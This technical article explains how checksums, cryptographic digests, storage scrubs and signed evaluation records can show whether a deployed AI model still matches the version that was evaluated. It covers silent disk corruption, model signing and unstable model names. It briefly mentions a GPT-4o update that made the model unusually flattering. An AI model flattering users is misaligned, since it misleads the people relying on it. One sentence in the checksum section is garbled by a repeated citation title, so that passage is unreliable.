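# Using backup-style integrity checks to audit whether an evaluated AI model has changed

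## How backup systems find corruption that nobody has noticed

Silent corruption is a change in stored or processed data that no component reports as an error. Operators of backup and storage systems look for it by rereading stored data and comparing it with values they recorded earlier, because otherwise the damage would be discovered only when somebody needed the data. The same kind of comparison can help an auditor determine whether an AI model in use is still the one that was evaluated.

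In Linux Magazine's *Integrity Check*, the owner of a folder of photographs copies it to a USB drive every week, but silent corruption can still spoil the backup. Suppose that in March a fault in the computer's drive changes a few hundred bytes in one picture. The drive returns the changed bytes without any error, and the picture keeps its name, size and date. If the backup program makes a fresh copy of the whole folder each week and keeps the last eight, all eight contain the damaged picture by the end of May. In September the computer's drive dies, and the owner restores the folder from the newest copy and finds the lower half of the picture grey. Every backup job correctly reported success, because the program had copied what was there. The time between a change and its discovery is the detection delay. Here it was about half a year, whereas a delay of four weeks would have left the owner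 with several good copies.

An AI model can also change without anyone noticing. A developer or customer evaluates the model, perhaps for dangerous capabilities or for its error rate on medical questions, and other people rely on the result for months. Meanwhile, an engineer converts the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a more compact format, a deployment script picks up the wrong version, or the provider puts a new model behind the same name. The service still produces fluent answers, and nobody compares the model in use with the one in the evaluation report, so the change can go unnoticed until an answer goes badly wrong, and perhaps even after that.

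### Checksums and digests

Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, in groups of eight called bytes. To detect changed bits, storage systems keep a checksum, a short value computed from the data. Comparing the data with a second full copy would also reveal a change, but the copy would double the storage and the comparison wouldn't show which version is right. The simplest kind of checksum adds up all the bytes and keeps the last 16 bits of the total. To check the data later, the system repeats the addition and compares the result with the stored checksum.

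If a recomputed checksum differs from the recorded one, either the data or the recorded value has changed. A match is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If damage scrambles the data at random, a good n-bit checksum still matches about once in 2ⁿ cases, which is one in 65,536 for 16 bits and one in about 4.3 billion for 32. Real damage is often not random, and a plain sum misses some simple errors, such as two swapped bytes. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) detects errors better by treating the data as one long polynomial, dividing it by a fixed polynomial and keeping the remainder. With the usual divisors, it catches any single flipped bit and any run of damage no longer than the checksum.

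Size matters in practice. Network traffic already carries a 16-bit checksum, which *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025), *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025)

A paper on Globus, a service for moving large scientific files, calls the existing checks on transferred data inadequate, so Globus runs its own. The sending computer calculates a checksum as it reads the file. The receiving computer writes the file to storage, reads it back and calculates the checksum again. If the values differ, Globus repeats the transfer. Such errors are rare and often come in bursts from faulty equipment.

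Someone who alters data on purpose can defeat these checks. A CRC is simple enough to run backwards, so they can work out a few extra bytes that restore the old checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to make it infeasible to find a second input with the same output, called a digest. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) cites the recommendation of NIST, the US standards institute, to use secure hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest. The older MD5 is less secure but remains common because it is faster.

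Since 2004, researchers have known how to construct two different files with the same MD5 digest. A failing disk will not produce such a match by accident, so MD5 still works for detecting ordinary damage. But a supplier could deliberately construct two such files, submit one for evaluation and ship the other. An auditor who has to allow for that possibility needs SHA-256 or something as strong, and also has to keep the recorded digest where the supplier cannot replace it.

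Many systems use both checksums and hashes. The health check described in Veeam's *Performing Health Check and Repair for Unstructured Data Backups* applies a CRC to a backup's metadata and a hash to its data blocks. *EOS operational experiences and future challenges* (Peters, Caffy and colleagues, 2025) lists six options for EOS, the disk storage system at the physics laboratory CERN, from the quick adler32 checksum to SHA-256.

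### How data change without an error

Disk drives report many faults themselves. A drive stores error-correcting codes with its data and reports a failure when it cannot read a sector, so the operator learns of the loss. Silent corruption gets past those codes. In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2008) point to firmware as a cause. Firmware is the built-in software of drives and controllers, and it runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A firmware bug can put the wrong data on a healthy disk.

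A bit error flips one or more bits and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) reports a strong correlation between such errors and bad memory in CERN's computers, including those with error-correcting memory. In a torn write, the drive writes only part of a block, so the block contains both new and old data.

In a lost write, the drive confirms that it has written the data but never puts them on the disk, so the old contents remain, complete and readable. One disk model in the 2008 study had a bug that could cause this. When told to empty its write cache, the drive sometimes returned success before the data had reached the disk, and a power cycle at that moment destroyed them. A misdirected write puts the data at the wrong location or on the wrong disk. It destroys a block that nobody meant to change and leaves an outdated block where the new one belongs.

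Faulty memory can also damage a file on its way to or from the disk, as GridPP's *File Integrity Testing* notes. Damage on the way in leaves a bad file on the disk, while damage on the way out makes the check fail even though the stored file is fine. Samuel (2007), in *Big storage*, describes a server on which programs crashed at random and files failed their MD5 checks. The errors stopped after one memory module was removed, and the files on disk turned out to be sound. A mismatch can therefore arise anywhere on the path from disk to checker, and reading the file again on another machine can show which part is at fault. Defective processors can also corrupt data without raising an error, though for an AI model this matters mostly while the model is running. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that far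 too many defective processors pass factory tests.

### What a scrub does

A system that verifies a checksum at every read protects only the data that people use. Backups consist largely of files that nobody has opened in a long time, so operators also run a scrub, a scheduled read of everything stored.

The storage systems in the 2008 study, made by the company NetApp, show the mechanism well. They divide files into blocks of 4 kilobytes and write 64 extra bytes with each block, which include a checksum of the block. They also group disks into a RAID, an arrangement that stores parity alongside the data. Parity is a combination of the blocks on the other disks, calculated so that the system can work out any one missing block from those that remain. A scrub then goes as follows:

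1. The system reads every physical block on every disk, whether or not any user has asked for it.
2. It computes a checksum from each block and compares the result with the checksum in the extra bytes.
3. If the two differ, it rebuilds the block from the other disks in the group, after verifying the checksums of those blocks too.
4. If all the checksums match, it recalculates the parity from the data blocks and compares that with the parity on disk.
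5. If the parity differs, it writes new parity from the data.

The last step, writing new parity, is risky. When every checksum matches but the parity still disagrees, either the parity or one of the data blocks is wrong, and a system with a single parity disk cannot determine which. If a data block is wrong, replacing the old parity destroys the only remaining information about the block's correct contents. A second parity disk allows the system to identify the bad block.

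NetApp's systems started their scrubs on Sunday evenings, if load allowed, and took about two weeks on average to cover a whole group. CERN now uses a shorter cycle. According to its *EOS disk file repairs*, a scanner on each storage server starts every four hours, rereads the files it has not scanned in the last seven days and recalculates their checksums. Software Heritage's *Datastore Scrubber*, built for an archive of source code, reads continuously and saves a copy of each corrupt object with the record of the failure, so that investigators can examine it. The right interval depends on how long corruption can be allowed to go unnoticed.

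A system that scrubs its data should still check it at the moment of use. AWS's backup service verifies checksums before it uses data, replaces data that fail with a correct copy, and fails the job if it cannot. The undated forum post *Corrupted chunks* gives one customer's account of a cloud provider that relied on its background job alone. A bad batch of drives reportedly caused so much damage that the job slowed down, and customers downloading their files reached the damaged pieces before the job did. The account deserves some caution, but it is plausible that a scrub that also has to handle repairs runs slowest when there is the most damage to find.

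### Why a block can pass its checksum and still be wrong

In a lost write, the system sends new contents and a new checksum to a block that holds last month's versions of both. The drive confirms the write, but neither reaches the disk. At the next read, the old contents are undamaged and match the checksum stored next to them, so the check passes even though the contents are out of date. A misdirected write can also pass the check when a block arrives at the wrong address together with its own valid checksum.

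For this reason NetApp's extra bytes also record each block's identity, meaning the file it belongs to and its position in that file. When a program reads the file, the file system compares the recorded identity with the one it requested. Bairavasundaram and colleagues found blocks that passed their checksums but failed this comparison on only 365 of their 1.53 million disks. Without the identity check, users of those systems would have received the wrong data with no warning. A scrub cannot make this comparison because it works below the level of files and has no information about which file a block should belong to.

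An identity check cannot detect outdated data, because an older version of the same part of the same file has the same identity. One remedy is to store the checksum apart from the data. The ZFS file system stores each block's checksum with the pointer to the block, so an outdated block does not match the checksum. Google's *Silent Data Corruption* recommends mixing an object's identifier, a sequence number or a timestamp into the data before computing the checksum, which helps detect objects that have been swapped.

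CERN ran into a related problem with its EOS storage system, which can split a file into blocks and spread them over several servers. Ségransan (2024), in *Implementing FSCK for Erasure Coded Files in EOS*, explains that the checking program compared each block only with its own checksum. In some cases the software had recomputed the checksum of a corrupted block, so repairs appeared to succeed but left the file with the wrong contents. The developers added a monthly check that the blocks still combine into the original file.

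The same gap exists for AI models, where it is probably the more important one. The files of an old or wrong version of a model are intact, so each will match any checksum supplied with it. To detect the substitution, an auditor needs a digest recorded at the time of the evaluation, labelled with the model and version, and stored separately from the files.

### What sync tools skip

Many copying tools avoid reading every byte because it is slow. By default, the widely used program rsync uses what its manual calls a "quick check", which skips a file if its size and modification date are unchanged. This catches ordinary edits, because saving a file normally updates its date, but it can miss corruption from a drive fault, which changes the file's contents without updating the date.

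In *Disabling "quick check"* (Korb, 2015), an rsync user named Clint Olsen describes a consequence of this. After a drive developed errors, Olsen replaced it and copied the data across. Some files had been corrupted without changing in size or date, so rsync had skipped them in every backup since. The shortcut had hidden the damage, but by luck it had also kept rsync from overwriting the clean copies in the backup.

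To find the damaged files, Olsen had to turn the shortcut off. Korb explained that the option to ignore dates makes rsync go through every file again, but that listing the corrupt files requires the much slower checksum option with a dry run, which reports differences without copying anything. Olsen's dry run started at 1:30 a.m. and was still running when Olsen next wrote to the mailing list. It was finding the right files, with entries that showed changed contents but an unchanged date.

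Olsen wanted to copy from the backup to the computer. The same options in the usual direction, from the computer to the backup, would have replaced each clean file with its damaged counterpart. Rsync verifies that a transferred file has arrived as sent, but this check doesn't detect damage that was already in the file. Even with the default settings, rsync will copy a damaged file over the clean backup once the file's modification date changes, for instance when the owner of a damaged photograph adds a caption and saves it.

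Comparing two copies can show that they differ, but not which one is right. That takes a third piece of evidence from before the damage, such as a recorded checksum. According to an answer on the EOS user forum, *Change/repair checksum of disk replica*, if a file disagrees with the checksum in the central catalogue, the catalogue is probably right, although a file with only one copy then can't be repaired.

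The sync shortcut of comparing file sizes and dates is even less reliable for model files than for photographs. The size of a weight file depends on the number of weights and the number of bytes for each, so two versions of a model with the same architecture and number format usually have files of the same or nearly the same size. That leaves only the date to distinguish them, and deployment tools often copy or reset dates.

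### How often it happens

The best field data are old. Bairavasundaram and colleagues analysed logs from tens of thousands of NetApp storage systems at hundreds of customer sites over 41 months, starting in January 2004. The sample contained 1.53 million disks of 31 models, all shipped after January 2004. Some were cheaper "nearline" disks with a SATA interface, and the rest were "enterprise" disks with Fibre Channel. The systems recorded about 400,000 checksum mismatches on 3,855 disks.

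| | Nearline | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Disks in the sample | 358,000 | 1.17 million |
| Disks with at least one mismatch | 3,088 (0.86%) | 767 (0.065%) |
| Share with a mismatch in the first 17 months | 0.66% | 0.06% |
| Share with a mismatch per year, on average | 0.466% | 0.042% |
| Share with an unreadable sector per year, on average | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| Share of mismatches that scrubs found | 49% | 73% |

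Silent damage was far less common than the kind that drives report, and it was spread very unevenly across disks. The median corrupt disk had three mismatches and the worst had 33,000, and one per cent of the corrupt disks accounted for more than half of all mismatches. Among nearline models, the share of disks with a mismatch in the first 17 months ranged from 0.27% to 3.5%. A nearline disk with one mismatch had about a 60% chance of developing another within that period. In one storage system, 92 disks developed mismatches, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and suggests a fault in a shared part, such as a controller or adapter. Keeping two copies of a file on the same equipment is therefore less safe than the rate for a single disk would suggest.

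The share of mismatches that scrubs found is the strongest argument for scrubbing, because ordinary reads might have found those blocks only later or not at all. About 8% of mismatches surfaced only during RAID reconstruction, when a disk had failed and the system needed every remaining block to rebuild its contents. With single parity, a bad block at that point can cause permanent data loss. The paper's detailed results give the 8% figure for nearline disks, but its introduction and list of lessons give it for all mismatches. For some disk models, the share was above 20%.

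Later writers have misreported the result. For example, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) says the study found 30,000 mismatches that the RAID controller missed and only scrubbing detected. The study contains no such count. The number looks like a rounded 8% of 400,000, but those mismatches were found during reconstruction, after scrubbing had failed to catch them in time.

The true rates may have been higher than the measured ones, because the logs could include only mismatches that a check had found, and the researchers could not confirm that every disk had been scrubbed. The figures for nearline disks also include faults in the adapters that connected them, which the researchers knew had corrupted data with three of the models.

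In 2007, CERN studied the question with a test instead of logs. Kelemen describes a small program, fsprobe, which writes a known pattern of bits to a 2-gigabyte file, reads the file back and raises an alert if anything differs. It runs slowly to avoid disturbing other jobs, and one cycle takes 1 hour and 8 minutes. Each of six successive cycles uses a different pattern, so data left over from an earlier cycle stand out. On about 3,500 computers, the program detected some 1,000 incidents in 41 petabytes of traffic, roughly one per 41 terabytes, affecting about 170 machines. Some of the corruptions were flipped bits, and others were 64-kilobyte chunks of old data where new data should have been, much as a lost write would leave them. Some disappeared on a second reading.

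Since fsprobe tests its own scratch file, it gives no direct information about the files people care about. A companion paper by Bernd Panzer-Steindel covers those files. According to StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007), a check of 33,700 files found 22 corrupt ones, about one in 1,500. The same report describes a five-week run of the disk test in which 80% of the errors came from a single bug in how one make of disk worked with one make of controller. CERN fixed the bug by updating the firmware of 3,000 drives. CERN's results therefore largely reflect a defect in one combination of hardware, and it would be a mistake to generalize them to all disks.

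It is hard to say whether these rates still hold, because no operator appears to have published a comparable figure in 2025 or 2026. The best-known current statistics, from the storage company Backblaze, count failed drives, which an operator notices, rather than silent corruption. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) covers 354,415 drives, and Backblaze gives an annual failure rate of 1.36% for 2025. Peters and colleagues describe 111,000 disks at CERN with a raw capacity of 990 petabytes, and a background scan that covers all the storage servers, but do not report how much corruption it finds.

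Hardware has changed a good deal since the two old studies, and neither examined solid-state drives, which now hold many model files. The old rates also can't be reliably scaled up to today's larger disks, because the 2008 study found no clear relation between a disk's size and its chance of a mismatch. An auditor who needs a current rate for a particular system will have to get it from the operator's scrub logs.

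## Recording exactly what was evaluated

A storage system writes a checksum for each block when it stores the block, so a later scrub can check the block against it. Evaluating an AI model doesn't automatically create a similar record. The evaluator has to make one during the evaluation, because digests computed months later describe whatever files are there by then. This reference record is a signed list of digests and settings that an auditor can compare with later states of the system.

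The record starts with the model artefact, the stored files that make up the model: the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) and the prompt template (which arranges a conversation into a single text). The served configuration is the artefact plus everything else that shapes a user's answer in deployment: the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, settings, software and hardware. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that governance rules concentrate on the model itself, while many changes after release happen in the layers around it.

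### What goes unnoticed when an item is missing

Without a digest of the weights, an auditor can miss a new version of the model. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company replaced the preview of its V4-Flash model on 31 July 2026 with a release that had the same architecture and size and differed only in the later stages of training. The weight files of the two versions would have different digests.

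The small files need digests too. A prompt template may be only a few kilobytes, but it affects every conversation, and an edit can remove its standard safety instructions without changing the weights. An altered tokenizer can give the model the wrong tokens, and an altered configuration file can change how the software interprets the weights.

Numerical precision, the number format the system uses to store the weights and calculate with them, needs its own line in the record. Serving software can convert weights to a more compact format while loading them, so the files on disk still match their digests even though the model in memory is less precise. Hosts seldom publish the precision they use. Of the seven hosting services that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI stated it for each model. Together AI served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while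 Groq served the same model at an undisclosed precision.

The system prompt is the instructions that an operator places before every conversation. If the record omits it, the operator can edit it to change what the assistant refuses or recommends, and no file digest will change. The record should contain the prompt's full text as well as its digest, since a digest can show that the prompt has changed but not how.

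Filters are separate programs that block or flag inputs and outputs. An evaluation of harmful answers often measures the model and its filters together, so a good result may no longer hold once somebody loosens or removes a filter. The same model can also have different filters on different services. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own service does not. Since November 2026, DeepSeek has offered its safety check as an optional setting on each request, so two customers using the same model can have different protection.

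If the system looks things up before answering, the record has to identify the sources. Replacing a clinical guideline in the document collection, for example, can change the system's advice even though the model stays the same. An evaluator can compute digests for a fixed collection of documents but not for the open web, so for web search the record should name the search service and include the pages it returned during the evaluation.

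Sampling settings control how the system picks each word from the model's predictions. The usual ones are temperature, which sets the amount of randomness, and top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable candidates. Many recent models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. DeepSeek published its July results for V4-Flash along with the settings it used (maximum reasoning effort, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95) and the name of the program that ran the model as an agent. A customer who runs the same model at low effort could get noticeably worse answers, and no one could tell why from a record without these settings.

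Different serving software and types of hardware add numbers in different orders and round them differently, which occasionally changes a word and then everything after it. More seriously, a bug in a new software version can spoil answers even when every model file is intact. The record should also include routing, the rule that decides which model or machine handles a request. Without it, an auditor may not notice that a busy service sends some requests to a smaller model. None of the providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample reported the route in their responses.

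Finally, the evaluator should record the date and the results. An auditor needs the date to match the evaluation against a provider's list of releases and to work out how long a change went undetected. If the results are missing, the auditor can still detect a change but has no earlier performance to compare with when judging whether it matters. The evaluator should keep all the prompts and answers, because two versions can both get 4% of medical questions wrong but miss different ones. The saved answers may also be the only basis for a later comparison if the provider never releases the files.

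### A sample record

The following record describes an imaginary medical assistant, Heron 2. It shortens each digest to eight characters, but a real record would give all 64.

```
System         Heron 2, medical assistant
Evaluated      5-9 October 2026, by Northgate Testing
Files (SHA-256)
  weights-1-of-2.safetensors    7c1e04ab
  weights-2-of-2.safetensors    e90b5d27
  config.json                   41fa88c3
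  tokenizer.json                b2d6170e
  chat_template.jinja           0a93cc5f
Not covered    README.md
Precision      BF16 on disk and in memory
System prompt  full text attached; digest 93e2f60d
Filters        output filter DoseCheck 1.4, threshold 0.80
Retrieval      guideline collection of 1 October 2026;
               digest 5b08e1d4
Sampling       temperature 0.2, top-p 0.95, limit 2,000 tokens
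Routing        all requests to this model, no fallback
Software       ServeKit 3.2.1; container digest c617a2f8
Hardware       2 x NVIDIA H100
Results        1,200 medical questions, 48 wrong;
               300 dangerous requests, 291 refused;
               all prompts and answers attached; digest 18dd4e90
Signed         records@northgate.example, 9 October 2026
```

Northgate should compute the file digests on the machine that runs the evaluation, from the files that the machine loads. Copying the digests from the developer's download page is easier, but the published files could differ from the ones the evaluator received some weeks earlier. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, warns of a similar risk, that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication.

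The paper also distinguishes several kinds of claim that someone can sign. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, and a property claim attributes something to the model, such as a test score. The sample record contains both, so the score stays with the digests of the files that produced it.

### One signature over the whole list

A list of digests is useful only if nobody can change it undetected. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, protects the part of the record that covers files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes the core of the format as a list of all the model's files, each with its digest, and one digital signature over the whole list.

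To sign a model, the evaluator runs a program on the folder that contains it. The program computes a digest of each file and lists the file paths and digests in a standard statement. The *Statement layer specification* from in-toto gives this statement one field for the items described and another for what the signer asserts about them. The program then signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the program bundles the statement and signature with what a checker needs to verify them, such as a public key or certificate. The result is one small file that can be stored next to the model without altering it.

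To verify a model, the checker first confirms that the signature on the list is valid, then recomputes the files' digests and compares them with the list, according to *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for Sigstore's open-source program. Red Hat demonstrates this by signing a small IBM language model and then deleting the model's configuration file. Verification fails even though the weights are unchanged.

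With a single signature over the whole list, a mix of files from different releases fails the check. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but such a mix could then pass. For example, if a developer separately signed every file of version 1 and every file of version 2, a folder with the new weights and the old prompt template would pass every check, even though nobody had tested that combination.

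Some model files are tens of gigabytes, so the program can also split a large file into pieces and compute their digests in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests then computing a root hash, a single digest of the whole list of digests, so that other documents can refer to the entire model by one value. The root hash is convenient in a contract or evaluation report, but the record should still keep the full list, because a different root hash does not show which file has changed.

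The record also needs to list the files the signature leaves out. By default, the signing program ignores files belonging to the version-control system Git, and IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to exclude one more Git file. These exclusions are harmless, but an auditor who copied a longer list from someone else's script could leave an important file unprotected.

OMS covers files, but about half of the sample record is settings and results. The format has an optional section for additional fields, which Maruseac and colleagues said was awaiting future support. Google, which helped develop the signing program, said in 2025 that it was starting work with partners on including model cards (standard descriptions of a model) and evaluation results. In the meantime, an evaluator can write the settings and results to a text file, add the model's root hash and sign that file with the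 signing program.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed exactly these bytes, so the checker has to know whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, tells users to confirm that the signature on a Granite model belongs to a named IBM address. Without that step, a user could accept files that an attacker had replaced and signed under another name, because that signature would also be valid.

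By default, the program uses Sigstore, which spares the signer from looking after a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore then adds a timestamped entry to a public log from which it cannot remove entries. A supplier who signs with only a private key could change the model, write a new record, backdate it and sign it. With the log, the supplier could still make a second record, but its log entry would show the later time.

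The signature is not evidence that the model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on training and data. If a developer trains a model on poisoned data and signs it, verification will still succeed. Similarly, signing a test score shows who reported it and makes later edits detectable, but the reader still has to decide whether that person measured it properly.

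A signature also doesn't show that a service is using the signed bytes, partly because every version of a model can have its own valid signature. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its online catalogue since March 2025, and it signs each version. If a deployment script fetches last year's version, the old files will pass verification against their old signature, and the auditor will need the evaluation record to notice the error.

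The other reason is that verification checks files on a disk, not the running program that answers users. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures each time somebody uses the model, and the Coalition for Secure AI says the check should ideally happen just before the software loads the files into memory. Even then, signing the stored files does not cover the service's outputs, as Sharif notes in a draft proposal for an internet standard.

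### Why a name cannot replace a digest

Most evaluation reports identify a model by its name, which is usually the only identifier available to customers who use the model over the internet. Some names are aliases, which the provider may point to a new version at any time. Others are snapshot identifiers, which should always refer to the same version.

For example, Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months. DeepSeek's change log gives their dates.

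| Version behind deepseek-chat | Date in the change log | Days until the next |
|---|---|---|
| V2-0517 | 17 May 2024 | 42 |
| V2-0628 | 28 June 2024 | 69 |
| V2.5 | 5 September 2024 | 96 |
| V2.5-1210 | 10 December 2024 | 16 |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 88 |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 150 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 32 |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | 7 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 63 |
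| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144 |

Six of the ten versions lasted less than ten weeks, and one lasted a week. Some of the differences between versions were large. The March 2025 release raised DeepSeek's score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 39.6% to 59.4%. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to an eleventh version, a mode of V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name in July.

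DeepSeek announced each of these updates, but a customer's program would have kept sending requests to deepseek-chat and receiving answers without any error. A report that "deepseek-chat" passed a test in September 2025 could refer to any of three versions.

A version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the name will always refer to the same model either. When DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026, it retired V4-Flash and temporarily routed requests for deepseek-v4-flash to the new model. Conversely, Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic's model identifiers have had no dates since the Claude 4.6 generation, although each refers to one fixed snapshot. An auditor has to look up what the provider promises about a name, and the documentation may not cover this. All nine model developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered names with a version or date, but only five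 documented a name that customers could pin to one version, and only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) discusses a similar range of names in Git, the system that most programmers use to track versions of their code. A Git branch name moves to newer code by design, as an alias moves to a newer model. A tag marks a fixed point, such as a release, but only by convention, because somebody can move or delete it. A snapshot identifier is much like a tag, since it stays fixed only as long as the provider keeps its promise. Git also identifies each saved state by a hash of its contents, which doesn't depend on a promise because different contents produce a different hash.

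Some hosted models have identifiers of this last kind. Replicate's *Model versions* explains that the company, which runs models for customers, publishes a new version whenever an author retrains a model, fixes its code or updates software it depends on. Customers can call a version by a 64-character identifier, the length of a SHA-256 digest. Abraham and Bucknall describe these identifiers as content hashes and found that old versions stayed available. They consider this the strongest link between a name and a fixed version in their sample, and conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one evaluated.

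That conclusion probably goes too far for some models. *Model Storage & Images*, a technical comparison of Replicate with a rival platform, explains that Replicate packages a model as a container image, a bundle of software with its own hash. Some images include the weights, but many download them from elsewhere when the model starts. The hash then fixes the instructions for fetching the weights but not necessarily the weights. If somebody replaced the file at the download address, the same version could load different weights. An evaluator should therefore check where the weights come from and record their hashes separately.

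Replicate's content hashes also don't cover every model it offers. Customers call its more than 100 "official" models by owner and name alone, and Replicate's *Official models* lists as an advantage that the company keeps them up to date with the latest version. Replicate's *Run all models with the same API endpoint* (2025) says that both kinds of model have used the same web address for requests since August 2025, so a customer's code can look almost the same whether it requests a fixed version or the newest one.

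### When a result stays attached to a system

Ristea and Mavroudis give a formal account of what a name has to do for an evaluation to remain usable. Let I be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and S the set of possible system configurations. A resolution is a mapping

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

which takes each identifier to the configuration it denotes, or to ⊥ if it denotes nothing. Their notion of configuration is broad and includes the prompts, filters, software and hardware as well as the weights.

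An identifier is a stable reference over a context if it points to the same configuration at every observation in that context. The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. According to DeepSeek's change log, deepseek-chat pointed to a single model version from 21 August to 21 September 2025, but not throughout that autumn. Even for the shorter period, the log can't establish that the whole configuration stayed the same, because it might not mention a new filter or a change of hardware.

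A claim about a system is bound if its identifier is a stable reference over the context in which people will use the claim and leads to an actual configuration. Otherwise, the claim is unbound. The second condition is necessary because a retired name that always returns an error is stable, but nobody can use it to reach the system that was tested.

A claim that isn't tied to an exact version of a model may still be true. "Heron 2 gets 4% of medical questions wrong" asserts both that some system had that error rate and that people who use Heron 2 today are using that system. Careful testing can support only the first assertion. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made the model unusually flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Because the model's name stayed the same, researchers who had tested it shortly before could not know whether their findings still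 applied. If another team had tried to repeat their work that week and failed, the cause could have been an error in the original study, a difference in method or the update.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a reference unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they set no threshold for a material difference. Presumably, new weights count and replacing a server with an identical one doesn't. For changes between these extremes, the evaluator has to decide which ones matter, preferably before any occur, and record the decision.

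### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Some providers attach information about the system to each response. The most detailed example that Ristea and Mavroudis found was OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI described as identifying the configuration behind a response. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed. If the code changed only when the system did, it could serve as a rough substitute for a digest when the model's files are unavailable.

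Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, or 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests to one model, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices). All requests came from one account in the United States over a stable internet address. Because they held everything on the customer's side constant, they attribute the remaining variation to OpenAI's systems.

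| Model name | Kind of name | Different codes | Share of the most common code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | dated snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | dated snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | dated snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | dated snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the most stable snapshot returned 37 different codes in two months, and its most common code appeared in fewer than one in five responses. An auditor who treated every new code as a sign of change would have raised many alarms. The survey is therefore evidence that system_fingerprint cannot serve as a stable reference.

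It gives much weaker support to the conclusion that dated snapshots do not lead to a consistent system. OpenAI has never publicly documented what the code represents. A new code might reflect new weights, but it might equally reflect a software update or a different group of servers, and the survey did not test whether answers changed along with the codes. Under Ristea and Mavroudis's definition, a reference fails only if the configurations differ materially, and 37 codes do not show that they do. Without knowing what goes into the code, an auditor also can't take a repeated one as proof that the weights or filters are unchanged.

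Still, the set of codes seen over many requests seems to carry some information about the model version, even though a single code reveals little. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI said it pointed to, while the May and November 2024 snapshots shared none with any other name in the survey. An evaluator who receives such codes might as well save them with the answers, since doing so takes almost no effort. The option is disappearing, though, because OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer developer interface.

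## Comparing stored model files with the record

A reference record describes the files on the evaluator's machine, but users get their answers from copies, which for a large model have passed through several stores. Suppose Heron 2, the imaginary medical assistant, has 140 GB of weights. After the evaluation, an engineer uploads the tested files to a registry, a shared store from which servers fetch models. The registry sends copies to data centres in three regions. Each server downloads a copy to its local disk, and the serving software loads that copy into memory. A fault can occur at any of these steps, and a comparison at one step cannot detect a fault introduced at a later one.

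### From the evaluator's store to the server

During the upload, the engineer may choose the wrong folder, or faulty equipment may change a few bytes. Network hardware has its own checksums, but Google points out that a network processor can damage data before the hardware checksum protects it. Amazon's storage service S3 calculates a checksum of each arriving file and, according to AWS, compares it with the sender's value before storing the file. The sender can supply a value calculated earlier, ideally the digest in the reference record, because the wrong folder will then fail the check. If the upload program instead calculates a new checksum from whatever the folder contains, the wrong folder will pass as long as it arrives intact.

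A storage service may receive a large file in parts and combine the digests of the parts into one value, which will not equal the plain SHA-256 digest of the file. To avoid mistaking this difference for a change to the file, the evaluator can find out which method the registry uses and record the registry's value alongside the SHA-256 digest.

The files may sit in the registry for months, where silent corruption can damage them or a colleague can overwrite them with a newer version under the same name. Detecting either fault requires rereading the stored bytes. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content* (2025) announced a job that does this inside the storage service, so the owner doesn't have to download 140 GB to check the files.

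A likely fault with regional copies is an update that reaches only some of them. For example, two regions might have the new prompt template while the third still has the old one. Comparing the regions with each other would reveal this, but it would miss a wrong file that had reached all three, so each region's copy needs to be compared with the record. Google also recommends calculating the checksums of important copies on different machines, because a defective processor can produce a wrong result.

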